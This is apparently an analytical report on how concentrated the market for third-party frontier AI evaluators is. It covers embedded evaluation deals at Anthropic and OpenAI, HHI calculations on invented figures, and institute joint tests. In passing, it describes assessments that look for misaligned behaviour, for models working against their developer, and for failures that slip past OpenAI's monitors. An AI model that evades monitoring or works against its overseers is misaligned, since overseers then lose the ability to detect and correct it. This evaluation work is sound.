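METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, including its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but it does accept free access to models and the computing needed to use them. Its donors have included the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, foundations such as Pew and Packard, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It may still take money from other employees. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, once wrote that the group was open to donations from individual staff at AI developers if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still doubt METR's independence,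 citing its links with people who work for Anthropic or have invested in the company.

Faculty's arrangement is very different because Anthropic pays for its work directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and the company says it would prefer pooled or government money in the long term. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, which announced in December 2025 that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would be trained on its Claude models and that the two companies would form a joint business group. On the day the evaluation deal became public, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, a condition Accenture would have difficulty meeting.

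Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) works this out at roughly $200 million a year from each company, which would be nearly three times the commitments METR raised in six months. Accenture could easily afford it, with revenue of $18.72 billion in a single quarter. It is less clear how much of the money would pay for evaluators. Anthropic describes it as an investment in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, while Accenture describes it more broadly as an investment in AI safety, which could include a great deal of spending that adds no one able to test an unreleased model. Both companies' figures are expectations, so they don't yet show that the capacity exists.

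### The embedded agreements of 2026

#### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic announced its agreement with Faculty on 18 September, six days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators. Faculty will red-team models (try to make them misbehave), assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Its staff will have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own employees, so they should be able to watch models during training and follow decisions about building and releasing them. Accenture promised "a dedicated team" but did not give the team's size in its announcement. The five-year period applies to the investment, and the companies have not tied it to the length of any assessment.

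Faculty joined Accenture only in March 2026. Accenture says its new unit has tested models for some of the world's leading AI laboratories, so it probably has relevant experience, although this is again a supplier's account of its own business. The agreement is not exclusive. Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and Accenture planned to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. If Accenture sells the service widely, Faculty could become another supplier that several developers share. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few entities.

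METR, with six staff, and SecureBio joined Anthropic's programme in October. Before that agreement, Anthropic had described METR as one of several nonprofits that would try out elements of embedded evaluation with their own funding. A developer can therefore have one evaluator it pays and another it doesn't, and readers can compare their findings where both examine the same question.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

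OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. They cover alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. OpenAI presented them as a first phase, with more to follow, and linked them to its commitments under the White House accord.

The terms of Apollo's six-person, four-month assessment of OpenAI are the most fully described. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo had not announced a start date. The team will receive training data, checkpoints, relevant code and the results of reinforcement learning, with the available reasoning and rewards. The access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. Apollo can suggest employees for OpenAI's approved list of interviewees. If someone not on the list approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public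 Radio reports.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one covering evaluations, internal use and whether harmful reasoning would be detectable. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It can publish information from conversations with employees only with a formal statement from OpenAI or independent confirmation. If OpenAI declines to give a statement, Apollo may say so.

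METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can question relevant checkpoints and read OpenAI's monitoring records and records of the model's attempts at tasks. Within the agreed access, METR chooses what to investigate first and how to search for problems. The agreement for a second piece of work, another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring system, was still preliminary in November. Mowshowitz's account of METR's terms doesn't give a team size or a length for the first assessment.

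For its six-week review, Transluce has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones. The team size is unconfirmed.

Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to monitor training and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. ITPro reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That description fits the published aims better than "independent assessment", because Goodfire will help OpenAI improve its models as well as examine them. The size of Goodfire's team and the length of its stay are unconfirmed. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A sale would have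 given OpenAI the expertise, but other developers might have lost an outside supplier.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

#### The earlier pilot

METR already had some experience of this kind of access. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review. According to CNA, they could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a full 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose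 those redactions. Apollo negotiated more freedom over disclosure a few months later.

If all six Apollo researchers work full time, their assessment will take 24 person-months, compared with about one and a half for the pilot. Redwood took part in the pilot but is not among OpenAI's four November assessors, so it may be one of the few organisations that could help with the monitoring work if METR became unavailable. However, Redwood sent one researcher to the pilot for three weeks, which does not show that it could supply a whole team.

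Embedded work may also make developers less willing to share evaluators. According to CNA, AI companies worry that outside staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so those worries have not prevented all sharing. If developers demand separate teams, an evaluator will need more staff to serve the same number of clients, and the smallest groups may have to work with only one developer.

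### Do the agreements add cyber-testing capacity?

None of OpenAI's four agreements clearly adds capacity to test what its models can do in a cyberattack. METR's planned monitoring assessment comes closest, because testing a monitor requires thinking like an attacker. But it would measure how well OpenAI can notice and stop its own agents, not whether a model could break into a hospital or a bank. Apollo might come across hacking while studying internal use, but it would be looking for signs that the model was working against its developer. OpenAI would still need Irregular, a government institute or its own staff to run a cyber test.

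Faculty is the most likely of the new embedded evaluators to add capacity for cyber testing. Its remit includes red-teaming and safeguards, and Accenture says the team will combine expertise in AI, security and particular industries. Accenture can also recruit from its existing cybersecurity business. Neither company has said the work will include cyber capability tests. A published cyber assessment or a description of test networks Faculty has built would be much better evidence of new capacity than the billion-dollar investment figure.

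## How to define the market and measure its concentration

Two evaluators, such as Faculty and Irregular, compete only if a developer could use either of them for the same test before the same release. Economists decide which suppliers belong in a market before they calculate market shares, because each share depends on who else is included. An evaluator that carries out eight of the ten cyber engagements in a year has 80% of a market for cyber tests. If the market includes all third-party evaluation, with 100 engagements that year, those eight make up only 8%.

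An engagement is one evaluator's work on one model, or on one set of a developer's safeguards, in one risk domain. The relevant market is the set of evaluators that could replace one another for a given test within a given time. Competition authorities define markets for many kinds of products, and much of their method also suits evaluators. Their best-known test relies on prices, though, and some evaluators don't charge.

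### Substitution by buyers and suppliers

Under the European Commission's 2024 notice on market definition, two products belong in the same market if customers would readily switch from one to the other when the terms of the first get worse. Besides price, these terms can include quality, lead time and reliability of supply, all three of which matter to a developer with a release date. A biology report from SecureBio can't replace a missing cyber report, so for a developer these are separate markets.

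Substitution can work in only one direction. In one Austrian telecoms merger, the Commission found that fixed internet was a poor substitute for mobile data, but in a later one it found that households could use mobile internet in place of a fixed line. Similarly, an evaluator that runs long attacks on simulated networks could probably also run a set of short hacking puzzles, but an evaluator that has only run puzzles would struggle to build a simulated network. The market for puzzles would therefore include both evaluators, while the market for network attacks would include only the first.

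Market definition should also account for depth of access. Charnock and colleagues point out that most third-party evaluations have not reached developers' live internal systems. An organisation that has only tested models from outside may not be able to replace an embedded team, so embedded evaluation is probably a separate market. Audits probably are too, because an accounting firm might be able to carry out a compliance audit without being able to test a model. Illinois's SB 315 provides for an annual compliance audit and, in a separate clause, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

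In a smaller number of cases, the Commission also considers how easily suppliers can switch between products. Buyers of stainless steel can't use one grade in place of another, but manufacturers can switch the same equipment between grades quickly and at little extra cost, so the Commission put the grades in one market. It found, however, that mozzarella makers could not start producing ricotta without significant cost and delay. Evaluators moving from biology to cyber are more like the cheesemakers, since they need different experts and test material.

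Within a single domain, evaluations are more like trains and gas turbines. Each customer orders its own design and couldn't use another customer's instead, but the same few manufacturers can bid for every order, so the Commission can treat all the orders as one market. Similarly, every frontier model needs a cyber test adapted to it, but if the same evaluators can adapt their tests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three developers are buying in one market for cyber tests. The case for a single market is weaker if each developer has its own security approval and an evaluator has passed only one.

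Two markets remain separate even if one supplier can serve both. In a case about coated steel, the Commission kept two products apart because only one competing supplier could make both on the same production line. It considered that supplier's flexibility later, when it assessed the strength of competition. The UK AI Security Institute tests both cyber and biological capabilities, but most evaluators can't, so cyber and biological evaluations remain separate markets, and the institute belongs in both.

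A market also has a geographic boundary. Location matters little when an evaluator can test a model remotely, but it matters more for embedded work, which may require staff on the developer's premises, and for tests that use one government's classified knowledge.

### The test of a small price rise

Authorities often test a proposed market boundary by imagining that one company controls everything inside it. They ask whether this hypothetical monopolist could profitably raise prices by a small but lasting amount, normally 5 to 10%. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would leave, the boundary is too narrow. The authority then adds the products those customers would switch to and repeats the test. Once the increase would be profitable, the products inside the boundary form the market.

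Economists disagree about how much weight to give the test. Shapiro (2024), in *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines*, warns that the 2023 US guidelines may weaken enforcement by giving the test a smaller role. The Commission uses the test mostly as a way of thinking about other evidence and is not required to apply it with real figures.

The test can't be applied to METR's risk assessments because METR takes no fee, and a 10% increase on zero is still zero. Kalkar and colleagues explain that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in to them or commissions and pays for them. Only the second kind has a price that could rise, and even there the test would probably mislead. The fee is likely to be small compared with the cost of delaying a major release, so a developer would pay 10% more without looking for another supplier. Taken literally, that result would place every paid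 evaluator in its own market, including those with capable rivals.

For free products, the Commission can consider a fall in quality instead. In its case against Google over Android, it asked whether phone manufacturers, users and app developers would leave Android's app stores after a small but lasting fall in quality. The EU's General Court accepted this as relevant evidence in 2022 and did not require the Commission to specify exactly how large the fall would be.

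Asking whether customers would switch if quality fell is a poor test for evaluators, because the developer that chooses the evaluator may not mind a less thorough evaluation, and may even prefer one. Regulators, customers and members of the public who rely on the report would lose most, but they had no part in choosing who wrote it. The Commission recognises a similar problem in medicine, where patients take the drugs but doctors and insurers influence which ones they get. If a developer stays with a weaker evaluator, that is therefore little evidence of whether a good substitute exists.

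### Asking who could take over in time

A market definition is more useful if it includes only the evaluators that could take over an evaluation before the release date. To identify them, an analyst takes a specific test, model and deadline, and assumes that the current evaluator withdraws today. The analyst then estimates how long each other candidate would need to agree terms, pass the developer's security checks, get access, adapt its tests, run them and report. A candidate belongs in the market if it could finish by the deadline and has staff who are free and willing to do the work.

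Suppose the developer gives 14 days' notice. An evaluator with an existing agreement can finish in 12 days: two to get access, three to adapt its tests, five to run them and two to write up the results. An equally skilled newcomer needs another 30 days for the contract and security checks, so it would miss the deadline and fall outside the market, even though it might produce the better report.

Competition law already takes time into account when defining markets. The Commission has separated peak from off-peak electricity supply and summer from winter air travel. When it considers whether a supplier could switch to a new product, it asks whether the supplier could deliver about as quickly as a customer could switch to an existing alternative. If the supplier would take longer, the Commission treats it as potential competition, which it examines separately and excludes from market shares.

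Evaluators could enter at very different speeds, so it makes sense to repeat the test for several periods, such as two weeks, three months and a year. CAISI might be able to take over a cyber test at OpenAI within weeks because of its earlier work there. Faculty might be able to do so in three months if Accenture's security staff can build the networks. A well-funded newcomer might be able to do so in a year. These are guesses based on what the organisations have said and done, and only records of actual replacements could confirm them.

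The main weakness of a time test is that the deadline is set by the developer, who can make the market look narrower by giving less notice. Competition lawyers call the opposite problem the cellophane fallacy, after a US case about wrapping materials. If a monopolist has already raised its price as far as it profitably can, any further rise will drive customers to poor substitutes, and the market will look wider than it is. The Commission may correct for this by starting from the price that more effective competition would produce. An analyst of evaluators can similarly run the time test twice, once with the developer's actual deadline and once with the 20 business days in the AEF-1 standard.

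Another weakness is that the list of candidates may be too short. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes how Fairfield Medical Center, an Ohio hospital in financial trouble, looked for a buyer in 2024 and found a local competitor. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pressed it to search more widely. Several potential buyers then came forward, and one with no hospital in the area announced the purchase in September 2026. A developer that has contacted only the evaluators it knows may also have more options than it thinks. But the hospital's search took nearly two years, and a developer two weeks from a release can't search for long.

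### Deciding whom to count

Two analysts can get very different market shares from the same system cards if they treat in-house teams, government institutes and subcontractors differently. The rules below are meant to count how many separate outside sources of evidence developers have.

Market shares exclude developers' in-house teams. The Commission usually bases shares on sales to third parties and leaves out what a company supplies to itself. A developer's own team may be the quickest to repeat a failed test, but the public would then be relying on the developer's account of its own model. Whether a developer has such a team is still worth recording, because if an evaluator withdrew, a developer without one could lose all its evidence about the risk, rather than just its outside check.

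Analysts should count government institutes that have evaluated frontier models, because a developer can use their findings alongside or in place of a private evaluator's. Analysts should also publish concentration figures that exclude these institutes, since a change in government policy could remove one from the market.

For subcontracted work, the engagement is credited to the organisation that ran the tests and is responsible for the result. An organisation that only lent a tool or built part of the environment gets no share. For example, Anthropic's use of Irregular's SOLVE framework to score Claude Opus 4.5 would not by itself count as an engagement by Irregular. If two organisations did the work jointly, as METR and Redwood did in their pilot at OpenAI, each gets half. Companies with the same owner count as one, so Faculty's engagements count as Accenture's. These rules can hide a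 shared dependence, because three evaluators that rent their test networks from a fourth company would appear as three independent suppliers. The removal test described below is meant to catch this.

The count also requires choosing a period and a list of developers. A year is long enough to include several releases and short enough to leave out evaluators that have stopped testing. In a merger of wind turbine makers, the Commission similarly preferred to count contracts awarded rather than turbines installed, because of the lag between award and installation. Brundage and colleagues define frontier developers to include companies that significantly extend an existing model, for instance by training it further or giving it important new tools. Their definition produces more buyers than one limited to companies that train models from scratch.

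### Three measures of concentration

Let s₁ be the share of the largest evaluator in percent, s₂ the share of the next largest, and so on down to the smallest, sₙ. The simplest measure is the combined share of the top k firms:

Top-k share = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

The top-three share, which is the combined market share of the three largest firms, is easy to understand but does not show how those firms divide it. Three firms with 40%, 24% and 16% have a top-three share of 80%, and so do three with 70%, 5% and 5%, although developers in the second market depend far more on one supplier.

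The Herfindahl-Hirschman index uses every firm's share and squares it, so that large firms have a greater effect:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If one evaluator has 100% of the market, the HHI is 100², or 10,000, its maximum. If four evaluators have equal shares, it is 4 × 25², or 2,500. Divided by 10,000, the HHI is the probability that two engagements picked at random, with replacement, were done by the same evaluator.

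The effective number of evaluators expresses the same information on a more familiar scale:

Effective number = 10,000 ÷ HHI

Four evaluators of equal size have an effective number of four. If their sizes differ, the effective number is below four.

### An invented example

The following evaluators and figures are invented. Six evaluators carry out 25 engagements in a year, ten of them in cyber.

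| Evaluator | All engagements | Share | Share squared | Cyber engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40% | 1,600 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 24% | 576 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 16% | 256 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 8% | 64 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 8% | 64 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 4% | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 100% | 2,576 | 10 |

The HHI is 2,576, which gives an effective number of 3.9, so the market is about as concentrated as one with four evaluators of equal size. The three largest evaluators hold 80% of the market.

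In cyber, A has 80% of the engagements and B has 20%. The HHI is 80² + 20², or 6,800, and the effective number of evaluators is 1.5. A developer unhappy with A in cyber has only B as an alternative, but a reader who saw only the overall figures might think there were about three.

Including or excluding government institutes also changes the HHI. If C is an institute and the analyst excludes it, 21 engagements remain and the HHI rises to 3,288, even though the work done is the same. A report that gives an HHI without saying whether it includes institutes is therefore hard to interpret.

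### What the US thresholds mean

The US guidelines of 2023 class a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The Department of Justice and the FTC presume a merger between competitors to be illegal if it leaves the HHI above that level and raises it by more than 100 points (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2010 guidelines set these thresholds at 2,500 and 200. The 2023 guidelines were still current in autumn 2026, when Mondaq's review of the third quarter relied on them in discussing failing companies.

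In the example, the whole market and its cyber part are both above 1,800. The Commission sometimes leaves a market's boundary undecided when every plausible boundary leads to the same conclusion. An analyst could do the same here if the only question were whether the market is highly concentrated. The boundary would still matter to anyone deciding where to fund a new evaluator.

Suppose D and E, with 8% each, merged. The HHI would rise by 2 × 8 × 8, or 128 points, to 2,704. The agencies would presume this merger illegal under the 2023 guidelines but not under the 2010 ones. Yet if D and E did similar work, the merged group might have enough staff to replace C, which neither could do alone. A merger that raises the HHI could therefore leave developers better protected against the loss of a supplier.

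The agencies chose these thresholds to judge whether mergers harm competition, and nobody has shown that evaluation becomes unsafe at 1,800. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Congressional Research Service considered it unclear whether judges would give market structure as much weight as the agencies do. Other authorities use different cut-offs. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026), the Commission's April 2026 draft describes shares from 10% to just under 25% as moderate, from 40% to just under 50% as high, and of 50% or more as very high. On this scale, A's share is high in the whole market and very high in cyber. The Commission treats these bands only as reference points.

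A market with five or fewer evaluators always exceeds the US threshold of 1,800, because even five equal evaluators have an HHI of 2,000. The same is true of a domain with only five engagements in a year, even if a different evaluator did each one. An HHI above 1,800 among evaluators is therefore weak evidence of a problem by itself, but it is a reason to examine which developers depend on which evaluators.

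### Evaluators that developers do not name

When developers do not name the evaluators for some engagements, it is better to calculate the lowest and highest values the HHI could take. Ignoring those engagements would make the result wrong by an unknown amount.

Suppose the invented market has five more engagements by unnamed evaluators, making 30 in all. Concentration is lowest if five new organisations did one each. The sum of the squared counts is then 10² + 6² + 4² + 2² + 2² + 1² + 5 × 1², or 166. Dividing by 30² and multiplying by 10,000 gives an HHI of 1,844. Concentration is highest if A did all five, bringing its total to 15 and the HHI to 3,178. The effective number is therefore between 3.1 and 5.4, and the top-three share is between 67% and 83%.

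The whole range is above 1,800, so the market is highly concentrated whoever the unnamed evaluators are. But the total is so small that a sixth unnamed engagement would bring the lower bound down to 1,738, and the analyst could no longer draw that conclusion.

Other details can narrow the range. One evaluator's work on one model in one domain counts as a single engagement, so if all five unnamed engagements concern the same model and domain, five different organisations must have done them, and A can have done at most one. Concentration is then highest if the five largest evaluators did one each, which lowers the upper bound from 3,178 to 2,378. A developer could keep its suppliers confidential and still help narrow the range by stating how many it used and whether any were government institutes.

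The Commission can formally request sales figures from suppliers and use them to reconstruct a market, but outside researchers have to rely on what developers and evaluators choose to publish.

### Small samples

The HHI also tends to overstate concentration when an analyst sees only a small sample of the engagements. In a large market where ten evaluators have equal shares, the true HHI is 1,000. An analyst who picks five engagements at random can find at most five of the ten evaluators, and may find one of them twice. The HHI of such a sample is 2,800 on average, which would make the market look highly concentrated.

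To correct for this, let N be the number of engagements in the sample and n₁, n₂ and so on the number by each evaluator:

Corrected HHI = 10,000 × [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] ÷ [N(N − 1)]

The plain HHI includes the chance of picking the same engagement twice, which always counts as a match. The corrected HHI counts only pairs of different engagements. If the 25 invented engagements were a random sample from a much larger number, the corrected HHI would be 10,000 × 136 ÷ 600, or 2,267, and the effective number of evaluators would rise from 3.9 to 4.4.

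A full census doesn't need the correction because it has no sampling error. If the 25 engagements were all there were that year, A had 40% of them and the uncorrected HHI of 2,576 is right. Correcting a census can give a badly wrong figure. For example, if two evaluators did one engagement each and there were no others, each had half the market and the HHI was 5,000, but the corrected formula gives zero. An analyst who wants to predict next year's concentration could reasonably treat this year's engagements as a sample of what developers tend to do. The correction then applies, and the wide margin of error deserves as much attention as the corrected figure.

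The formula also assumes that engagements are missing at random. They probably aren't, since developers have more reason to leave out an evaluator that is secretive or that produced an embarrassing result. The upper and lower bounds do not need this assumption, so they are safer to use when developers decide what to disclose.

### Unequal engagements

The HHI so far weights every engagement equally. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, which could take 24 person-months, counts as much as SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra. A test that decides whether a developer releases a model counts as much as one that appears in an appendix.

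Analysts can give important engagements more weight and calculate the shares from the weighted totals. If each cyber engagement in the example counts three times as much as any other kind, A has 26 points out of 45 and B has 10. The HHI rises from 2,576 to 3,956 and the effective number falls to 2.5. The result depends heavily on the weight of three, which has no scientific basis. Analysts should therefore choose their weights before they see the results, and publish the unweighted figures too.

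Person-days would be a less arbitrary weight. The Commission usually starts from the value of sales and may also look at their volume. For evaluators that charge nothing, staff time is probably the closest equivalent to sales value. However, few system cards report it, and it measures only effort. A short test that finds a serious flaw can matter more than a long one that doesn't.

The HHI also leaves out capable evaluators that nobody hired. An organisation could have the staff, networks and security approval for a cyber test and still have a market share of zero. In markets where customers invite tenders, the Commission may look at the number of suppliers, and where capacity is strategically important, it may measure capacity. A list of organisations that pass the time test is a similar measure for evaluators.

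### How much each developer depends on one supplier

Market shares show how much work each evaluator does but not for whom. A developer's dependence on one supplier is the share of its engagements in a domain that its largest evaluator carries out. In the invented example, the ten cyber engagements might divide among four developers as follows:

| Developer | Cyber engagements by A | Cyber engagements by B | Largest supplier's share |
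|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 67% |

Three of the four developers depend entirely on A. Developer 4 depends mostly on B, which has only a fifth of the market, so even a small evaluator can be important to a particular customer.

### The removal test

The removal test measures what would happen to developers if an evaluator became unavailable, whether because of a security failure, a dispute over access or a sale to another company. It has five steps:

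1. Choose a risk domain and a deadline.
2. List the developers and, for each one, the evaluators that could deliver a usable result by then.
3. Remove one evaluator, along with any environment, tool or staff that others borrow from it.
4. Count the developers left with no evaluator able to meet the deadline.
5. Put that evaluator back and repeat the test for each of the others.

We first assume that no evaluator could take on a new developer in time. If A drops out of the invented cyber market, developers 1, 2 and 3 have no evaluator. If B drops out, every developer still has one, because developer 4 can still use A.

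Now suppose that B had done one engagement each for developers 3 and 4, instead of two for developer 4, and that A had done the other engagement for developer 4. A would still have eight engagements and B two, so the HHI would still be 6,800, but losing A would leave two developers without an evaluator instead of three. The difference can be larger in a market split equally between two evaluators, where the HHI is 5,000 whether they share every client or none. If they share every client, losing one evaluator leaves no developer without an evaluator, but if they share none and have the same number of clients, it leaves half the developers without one.

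Whether developers could replace an evaluator that withdrew depends on how much work the remaining evaluators can take on. If evaluator A withdrew and evaluator B had to do all ten cyber engagements, B would have five times its previous workload. An evaluator with two free staff may be able to help one developer, but not three in the same month. A careful test therefore assigns the displaced engagements one at a time and stops when the remaining evaluators run out of staff, because otherwise it could count the same evaluator as a backup for every developer.

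Under the European Commission's draft merger guidelines, the Commission would be unlikely to block a merger of two companies with overlapping research projects if at least three independent competing innovators remained, according to the National Law Review. A regulator could set a similar minimum number of evaluators for each kind of test, though three is a policy choice for mergers and has no special meaning for evaluators.

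The removal test shows what happens when an evaluator is absent, but not when one gets the wrong answer or when several share a faulty method.

Running the test with more than one deadline can help choose a remedy. If three developers have no cover at 14 days but all three have it at 20 business days, earlier access or a slightly later release would solve the problem without new evaluators. If they still have no cover after a year, someone probably needs to train or fund another team.

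## What the published record shows about concentration

To identify which developers would be left without an evaluator if one withdrew, an analyst needs a record of who tested which model. For most releases, the main public record is the system card. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traced each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to an evaluator and its funders.

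### What 75 system cards can show

Internal evaluations made up 68% of the total, which leaves about 166 that were not internal, or roughly two per card. Only a few outside evaluators recur across the cards, and some of them get money from the developers whose models they help evaluate.

The mapping is good evidence that outside work is a small part of what developers report. It is weaker evidence of how much outside testing takes place, because developers choose which tests to cite. It also provides little information about how much work each test involved.

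The totals cannot show how concentrated the market is, and the paper's abstract doesn't give individual evaluators' shares. Suppose ten organisations did the 166 outside evaluations. If they divided the work equally, the HHI would be 1,000. If one did 100 and the other nine shared the rest equally, it would be about 3,800. Someone reading the cards could find the evaluations thin and repetitive in either case.

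Even a full list of shares would need converting before anyone could compare it with the measures defined earlier. An evaluator that runs four cyber tests on one model has carried out four evaluations but only one engagement, so counting evaluations gives a larger share to organisations that run many short tests. A single figure for all 519 evaluations would also combine different risk domains, and perhaps several years.

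Interpreting the results reliably would also depend on the coding rules, which the abstract does not give. The most important rule is how the researchers handled cards that mentioned an outside evaluator without naming it. Leaving those cases out would make the outside share look smaller. Treating them as one "unknown" evaluator would make the market look more concentrated than it is. The abstract does include the caveat that the visible network reflects only what evaluators and funders disclose.

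### Concentration among funders

The mapping's most distinctive finding is that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly funds the outside evaluators. This funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if it were allocated by chance.

The comparison with chance matters because random giving also produces some concentration. Suppose ten funders are equally likely to make each of 20 grants. If each made exactly two, the HHI would be 1,000, but some will make more than others by chance, so the average HHI will be 1,450. A researcher can repeat the random draw thousands of times and count how often the HHI is at least as high as the real one. If it almost never is, the real concentration is significantly greater than chance.

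The strength of this finding depends on how the researchers defined chance. A large foundation can make more grants than a small one, so actual funding would probably differ from a baseline in which every funder is equally likely to make each grant, even if no funder had a special interest in AI. A baseline that accounted for each funder's budget would be a stricter test. The abstract does not specify the baseline or the size of the difference. The finding is therefore evidence that funding is not spread at random, but it does not show how much of the money comes from the largest few sources.

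Evaluators that share a funder can be less separate than they look. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that directs entrepreneurs' donations, describes grants to FAR.AI and Apart Research for evaluations of manipulation by AI models. Both were doing the work for the EU AI Office, and Apart's $200,000 grant paid for a six-month task force. They count as two evaluators, but if both depended heavily on the same donor, a change in that donor's priorities could leave the AI Office without either. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic support for outside assessment unpredictable and insufficient, though theirs is an opinion piece arguing for a different source of money. An analyst could test this risk by repeating the removal test with funders, removing one at a time and counting the evaluators that could no longer pay their staff.

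A funder's name can also mislead. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. A separate trust pays for the Board, but all of the trust's money comes from Meta. A list of funders that named only the trust would make the Board's funding look independent of the company.

### Unnamed evaluators and confidential contracts

The gaps in system cards vary by developer. Brundage and colleagues single out Google DeepMind for frequently mentioning third-party assessment without naming the people or organisations involved. They add that outsiders usually can't tell whether those assessors are free to discuss the work. Market shares based on named evaluators will therefore overrepresent suppliers to OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator that worked only for Google could have a recorded share of zero even if it were one of the busiest in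 the world.

Announcements can also distort the picture. Google publicised its work with the US government on pre-release testing of Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). An analyst who relied only on such announcements would attribute all of Google's outside testing to one government, even if private evaluators had done some of it.

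Contracts could fill some of the gaps, but developers and evaluators nearly always keep them confidential. Brundage and colleagues describe agreements negotiated one at a time, with terms on scope, access and publication that regulators and the public rarely see. Without those terms, a reader can't tell whether an evaluator that published nothing found nothing, had no right to publish or never ran the test. An exclusivity clause would matter even more for measuring concentration, because it could stop an evaluator from replacing another at a rival developer, and this restriction would not show up in public market shares.

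Secrecy may also help keep the market concentrated. Brundage and colleagues note that when a card does not name an evaluator, other companies have difficulty finding and hiring it. The evaluator loses publicity that might bring in a second client, and developers keep hiring evaluators they already know. Some secrecy is justified, for example where details would help someone build a weapon, but they argue that such reasons fall far short of explaining all the gaps. An evaluator's name alone would probably seldom be that dangerous.

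Their account covers practice only up to January 2026, before the embedded agreements. Where published sources were lacking, the authors relied on their own experience. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they are well placed to know what contracts contain but would also benefit from more demand for outside testing. The paper names four specialised private evaluators as examples (METR, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government institutes. It gives no market shares and calls the private field "small" without measuring it.

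### Who runs the government institutes' joint tests

Government institutes have published enough about their joint work to allow a proper count. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten institutes. The first, in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The second, in February 2025, tested two models in ten languages and had a separate cybersecurity part. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for data leakage, fraud and cyber abilities.

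The researchers recorded each institute's part in the design of each exercise, from leading the work to only translating, annotating or analysing, and separately whether it ran the models. This gave 29 records, since the United States did not take part in the third exercise. The institute's role is unknown in seven of them because the report on the first exercise names only the three institutes that led it.

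Singapore and the United Kingdom led all three exercises and ran models in each. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, while France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so only in the third. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the guides for marking the answers. The reports record no model runs by Kenya or Canada in any exercise.

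The HHI can be applied to the researchers' totals, counting each institute once for each exercise in which it had the role:

| Role | Institutes | Total count | HHI | Effective number of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded role | 10 | 22 | 1,033 | 9.7 |
| Ran models | 8 | 13 | 1,598 | 6.3 |
| Led an exercise or part of one | 4 | 8 | 3,125 | 3.2 |

Ten institutes took part, but leadership was as concentrated as if about three institutes had shared it equally. A reader who counted the names on the reports would greatly overestimate how many organisations decided how to test the models.

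Of the three roles, running models is the most useful for judging who could repeat a test. Even for this role, the figure of 6.3 is on the high side, because it counts a small variation on someone else's test as much as the main run. Singapore and the UK ran the main tests in both later exercises.

Money does not fully explain the division, since Canada is a high-income country and its recorded role was close to Kenya's. Adan and colleagues caution that the documents cannot show whether either country chose its role, and that a report may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. "None recorded" means only that the reports mention no model runs.

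The exercises also reveal a weakness in the rule that credits an engagement to whoever ran the tests. The rule gives Singapore all the credit for Kenya's fraud tasks. That is right for judging who could run the tasks again next month, but not who could write new ones, since Singapore's platform does not supply knowledge of how fraud works in Kenya.

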